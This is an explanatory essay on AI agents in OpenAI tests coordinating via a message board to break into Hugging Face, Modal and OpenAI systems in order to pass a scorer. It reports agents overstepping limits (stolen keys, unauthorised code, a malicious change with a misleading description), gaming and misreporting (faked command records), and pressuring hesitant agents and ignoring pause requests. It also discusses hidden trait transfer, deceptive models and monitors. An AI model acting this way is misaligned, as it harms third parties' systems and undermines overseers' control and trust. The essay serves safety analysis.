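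Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to help others learn about the scorer. An agent could leave behind a small program that reported what happened after the agent submitted its answer. OpenAI shut each agent down once it submitted, so only the others could use the report. Agents recruiting for these experiments looked for agents with little time left and pressured those that hesitated. One experiment revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer, which no agent could have learned this way on its own.

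The group was also clumsy. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. By 13 July they still had no general way to fool the scorer, but they didn't need one. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated days earlier.

The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read most of the records, and they warn that its summaries may make the agents look better coordinated than they were. The break-in itself is well documented, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events.

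### A modest motive and one main target

The agents were mainly trying to pass a test. The investigators had AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and 97 showed interest in the scorer or its code. This gives little support to the fear that an AI would seek power for its own sake. But 66 also showed a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure, which can help with almost any goal, so an AI with a trivial goal may still break into other people's systems. The investigators did not check these classifications closely, and an agent could have several motives.

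In this attack, hundreds of agents concentrated on one company, Hugging Face, rather than opening systems across society. The flaws they used there were in how the company processes datasets, not in software that runs everywhere. They also took over a customer's system at the cloud company Modal and, later, part of OpenAI's own research network. Wijk and colleagues did not study whether the agents used the same message board to attack anyone else.

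Two details make the incident more like the outside route. Artifactory, the server on which the agents exchanged messages, is a commercial product, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in it. An attacker could try those flaws on other companies that use it. Hugging Face is also a shared service, so an intruder who altered its public models could have harmed people who downloaded them. The company found no evidence that the agents had altered any.

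The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards that protect its released products to measure what the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model, and most of the rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident is therefore good evidence that large numbers of agents can organise a break-in without human direction, but weak evidence of how often a released model would try.

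### Hubinger's argument about copies

The inside route depends on how many organisations run the same model and whether its copies share its faults. In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave five reasons to think that advanced AI systems will probably be very similar. ("Takeoff" is the period in which AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world.)

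1. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so its developer can afford many copies. Adapting copies to new uses is much cheaper than training a new model for each.
2. Most other organisations will buy or license the first advanced model instead of training their own.
3. Those that do compete will imitate the methods that worked, because a failed training run is very expensive.
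4. Developers will use the first model to help build its successors, which will probably turn out similarly aligned or misaligned.
5. Less careful developers will eventually catch up with the first model, but by then the leading models will be far ahead of theirs.

If Hubinger is right, the models will tend to be either all aligned or all misaligned. Solving alignment once could then solve it nearly everywhere. People with aligned AIs would not have to fight a rival group of misaligned ones, and similar systems would more easily avoid conflicts with each other.

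One mistake could also put a misaligned model into most organisations at once. Its copies might cooperate easily, and they could wait to act together until the results would be impossible to reverse. People would then get no warning from an earlier, smaller failure. Hubinger concluded that developers must get the first advanced system right and can't rely on correcting it later.

The second reason has proved only partly true. Many organisations share models, but several companies have trained competing ones. Although these models have much in common, they differ enough that an attack on one often fails on another.

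A commenter on Hubinger's essay agreed that developers would use similar algorithms but expected them to adapt models with very different data. He thought these differences would affect alignment, so some copies might be aligned and others misaligned. Hubinger replied that further training mostly determines which task a capable model does, and doesn't change whether the model cares about the task or has some other goal.

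OpenAI's later tests partly support the critic. Running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold, so two customers running identical weights might see very different behaviour. But the result doesn't refute Hubinger, because the instructions could have suppressed the behaviour without changing the goal behind it.

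Safeguards that greatly reduce how often a model attacks may also be inadequate if the model is very widely used. Suppose a model attacks infrastructure in one task out of 1,000, and safeguards reduce this to one in 100,000. If customers give it ten million tasks a day, it will still attack infrastructure about 100 times a day.

### Do copies cooperate?

The critic also doubted that similarity would make cooperation easy, since humans are very similar and still fight. Even identical systems can conflict if each has a goal centered on itself, such as succeeding at its own task.

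The July agents fit Hubinger's prediction better than that one. They had separate tasks and separate scores, yet they shared discoveries freely, and some sacrificed their own runs. Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. They also found that agents often understood very terse messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

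But there are other explanations. OpenAI had trained models to collaborate in some settings, and it believes the unauthorised communication grew out of that training. And many of the agents that sacrificed their runs thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag too early. A group of different models might have cooperated just as well.

Some agents saw the message board, called the attack unethical in their reasoning and refused to take part. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The same weights therefore produced both refusal and participation, depending partly on what an agent had just read. This behaviour is more varied than "aligned together or misaligned together" suggests, although over 90% of the agents already on the board took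 part, which is close to what Hubinger feared.

The agents in July also had a message board. Copies working for different companies would need another channel to coordinate, unless they all reacted the same way to the same public event. Defenders therefore have another reason to keep agents from writing to services that other agents read.

### Traits that pass between related models

Copies of a model share goals because they share weights. Hubinger's fourth reason requires that a model can pass its traits on to successors with different weights, which is less obvious.

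The clearest evidence is a finding by Cloud and colleagues (2025), cited by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, that distillation can transmit traits that are invisible in the training data. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The researchers also found that misalignment could pass from one model to another in this way.

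The preference generally passed through the numbers only when the two models started from the same base model. A developer that uses one model to write training data for its successor therefore has more reason to worry than a rival that trains on the same data from a different base. The rival's model could still learn bad behaviour that is visible in the text, such as advice on how to cheat.

Filtering the training data would not reliably stop hidden traits, because a filter that removes sentences about owls would find nothing to remove in an ordinary-looking list of numbers. But the experiments tested simple traits under controlled conditions, so they don't establish how often a complicated goal would survive the many stages of training a commercial model.

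### Withdrawing a model instead of patching it

Nobody can reliably correct a model's goals the way a programmer corrects a faulty line of code, so the developer must restrict, retrain or withdraw the model.

After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted its weights and barred its own researchers from using it. It also paused part of the training of its latest models and held back its largest planned run. OpenAI says this caused significant costs and delays. No customers had to find a replacement, because OpenAI had never released the model. With the model withdrawn, outside investigators couldn't question it and had to work from records of what it had done.

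GPT-5.6 Sol is the more instructive case because customers were using it. Its agents made up only about 5% of those involved, but they reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI kept Sol available, and the investigators used it for their own analysis in August. The company relied on the safeguards around its released products and on new training and monitoring. That may be a reasonable choice, but it leaves the underlying tendency in place, just as a better firewall doesn't fix the vulnerable server behind it.

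Withdrawing a hosted model that thousands of organisations rely on would resemble a large cloud outage, because every customer would lose it at once. Customers with a second supplier could carry on if that supplier had enough capacity for everyone who switched. If hospitals and banks had no other way to do the work, the developer would be under great pressure to keep a suspect model running.

A developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, or models that other companies have trained on the withdrawn model's outputs.

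Finding a safe replacement could be just as hard. The developer's previous model may come from the same base model, and the next model may have learned from data that the faulty one wrote. Hubinger similarly argued that a deceptive model has less reason to avoid replacement if its successor will probably have similar goals. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether OpenAI's research model would have influenced released models indirectly, for example by writing their training data.

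### Would wide use expose a misaligned model?

The more organisations use a model, the more chances they have to notice that something is wrong with it. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of visibly misbehaving on each task, independently of the others. After three million tasks, the chance that it has visibly misbehaved at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000, or about 95%. By this reasoning, users should expose a widely shared fault long before it causes a catastrophe.

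The calculation fails if the model misbehaves only under conditions that haven't yet occurred. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face incident, had already described this danger in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. A model that understands its own training would have an incentive to appear safe while humans were in control. Three million good results would then be weak evidence of how it would behave once humans were no longer in control.

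Hubinger's critic still expected warnings. A misaligned AI might be too incompetent to hide its faults, get caught trying to deceive people, or take a desperate risk because its developer was about to replace it. Researchers might also demonstrate the problem in a laboratory. He thought similarity between models would have little effect on any of these. Hubinger disagreed about two of them, saying that a coordinated attempt is harder to bungle and that a model with like-minded successors has less reason to take a desperate risk.

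Another commenter pointed out that an AI needs separate abilities to deceive people, to take control, and to judge whether an attempt would succeed. The order in which these develop may be the crux. If deception and judgment develop before the ability to take control, the AI can wait, and its first serious attempt may succeed even though its abilities improved gradually. If judgment develops late, failed attempts will probably come first.

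The agents showed poor judgment in July. They ran a huge operation to avoid a check that didn't exist, and they wrote their plans openly in their reasoning. Some tried to falsify the record of their actions, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records contain faked commands, but these were small tests intended to fool an automated scorer, not people. The critic's prediction therefore holds for these models. Extending it to a patient model that knew what its developers were checking would be rash, because such a model would presumably leave less evidence.

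A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed its tests. The company's security alert came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out.

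The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that people will lose control of AI gradually. A gradual loss would leave more time for warnings than a sudden one, but it can also be hard to reverse, because each new permission may seem reasonable when an organisation grants it.

### From access to lasting control

An AI that breaks into a system may not be able to keep its access. Hugging Face cancelled its stolen keys and rebuilt the affected machines, and the remaining agents found that their access no longer worked. Most of the other agents had already stopped around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when many runs ended at once for reasons the investigators could not establish. An AI that runs on its developer's computers may also be shut down without warning.

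An attacker that wants to destroy data may need only a few hours of access if many organisations are vulnerable at the same time. A misaligned model that organisations already use could keep its access for longer, because that access is part of the service and nobody has a reason to revoke it until they suspect the model. But each customer chooses what the model may do. A company that lets its AI assistant draft payments but not send them limits the damage from both bad advice and bad intentions.

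Local differences also limit an AI's control. Two companies with the same model may give it different permissions, instructions and tools. An AI can work through these differences one by one far more cheaply than a human team. But it would have to do so without being detected, and in July the agents needed several days and a series of exploits to compromise one well-connected company.

Attacks on machinery face further obstacles. An intruder on a water company's office network still has to reach the computers that run the pumps, learn what each control does in that particular plant, and get past safety devices and people who can operate equipment by hand. A model that already helps the plant's engineers could know much of this, so lack of knowledge would hinder it less. An attacker may also need less knowledge to stop a service than to operate it.

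Government exercises give some idea of how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises run by the research organisation RAND. Participants played members of the US National Security Council during a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. After a simulated week, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through digital systems worldwide.

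The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the AI once it had spread so far. They asked for faster ways to analyse AI systems, backups for critical infrastructure and secure communications, and a plan for finding compromised machines and shutting them down.

These exercises help identify gaps in preparation, but they are not evidence that such an attack could succeed. The scenario assumes that AI agents have already gained control of robots and of water and power systems, and gaining that control is the hardest step. The players' difficulty in identifying the attacker is more realistic. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it didn't know which model had attacked it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

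### AI defenders and their blind spots

Hugging Face also used AI to defend itself. A language model that sorts security alerts helped detect the intrusion, and AI agents then reconstructed the attack from the log. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. If a misaligned AI attacks many organisations at once, similar AI tools could help all of them respond about as quickly.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading models hosted by other companies, but their safeguards blocked the requests because real attack commands look the same whether they come from a criminal or an investigator. Several supposedly separate defences were therefore unavailable for the same reason. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that it could run on its own machines. Diversity helped in this small example because the second model had different restrictions,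 not because it detected different things.

Shared blind spots are a harder problem. A defending model from the same family as the attacker, or trained on the same data, might mistakenly accept the attacker's reasoning as sensible. It might also agree with the attacker's goals and collude with it.

Wijk and colleagues saw something like the honest mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen keys to submit a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy to review the case, it suggested that the first copy might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

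Neither copy seems to have lied, but the investigators couldn't rule out deliberate deception in Sol's analysis. Models from other developers might have made the same mistake, since any reader who sees events only through one participant's notes may become too sympathetic to that participant. To find out whether the models' similarity matters, researchers would have to compare model families, as they would for code reviewers.

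OpenAI's results are more encouraging. Its monitors flagged the activity well when it later ran them on the agents' written reasoning. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved that monitor using knowledge of this incident, so it could perform worse on a new kind of attack. The method also depends on agents writing down their plans, as these agents did in July.

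Adding AI defenders helps less if they influence each other. Reid and colleagues warn of "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. Ten monitors that read each other's verdicts before deciding may be little better than one. A company would do better to have a few models from different developers judge the raw evidence separately, and to give at least one person authority to stop the system while the models disagree.
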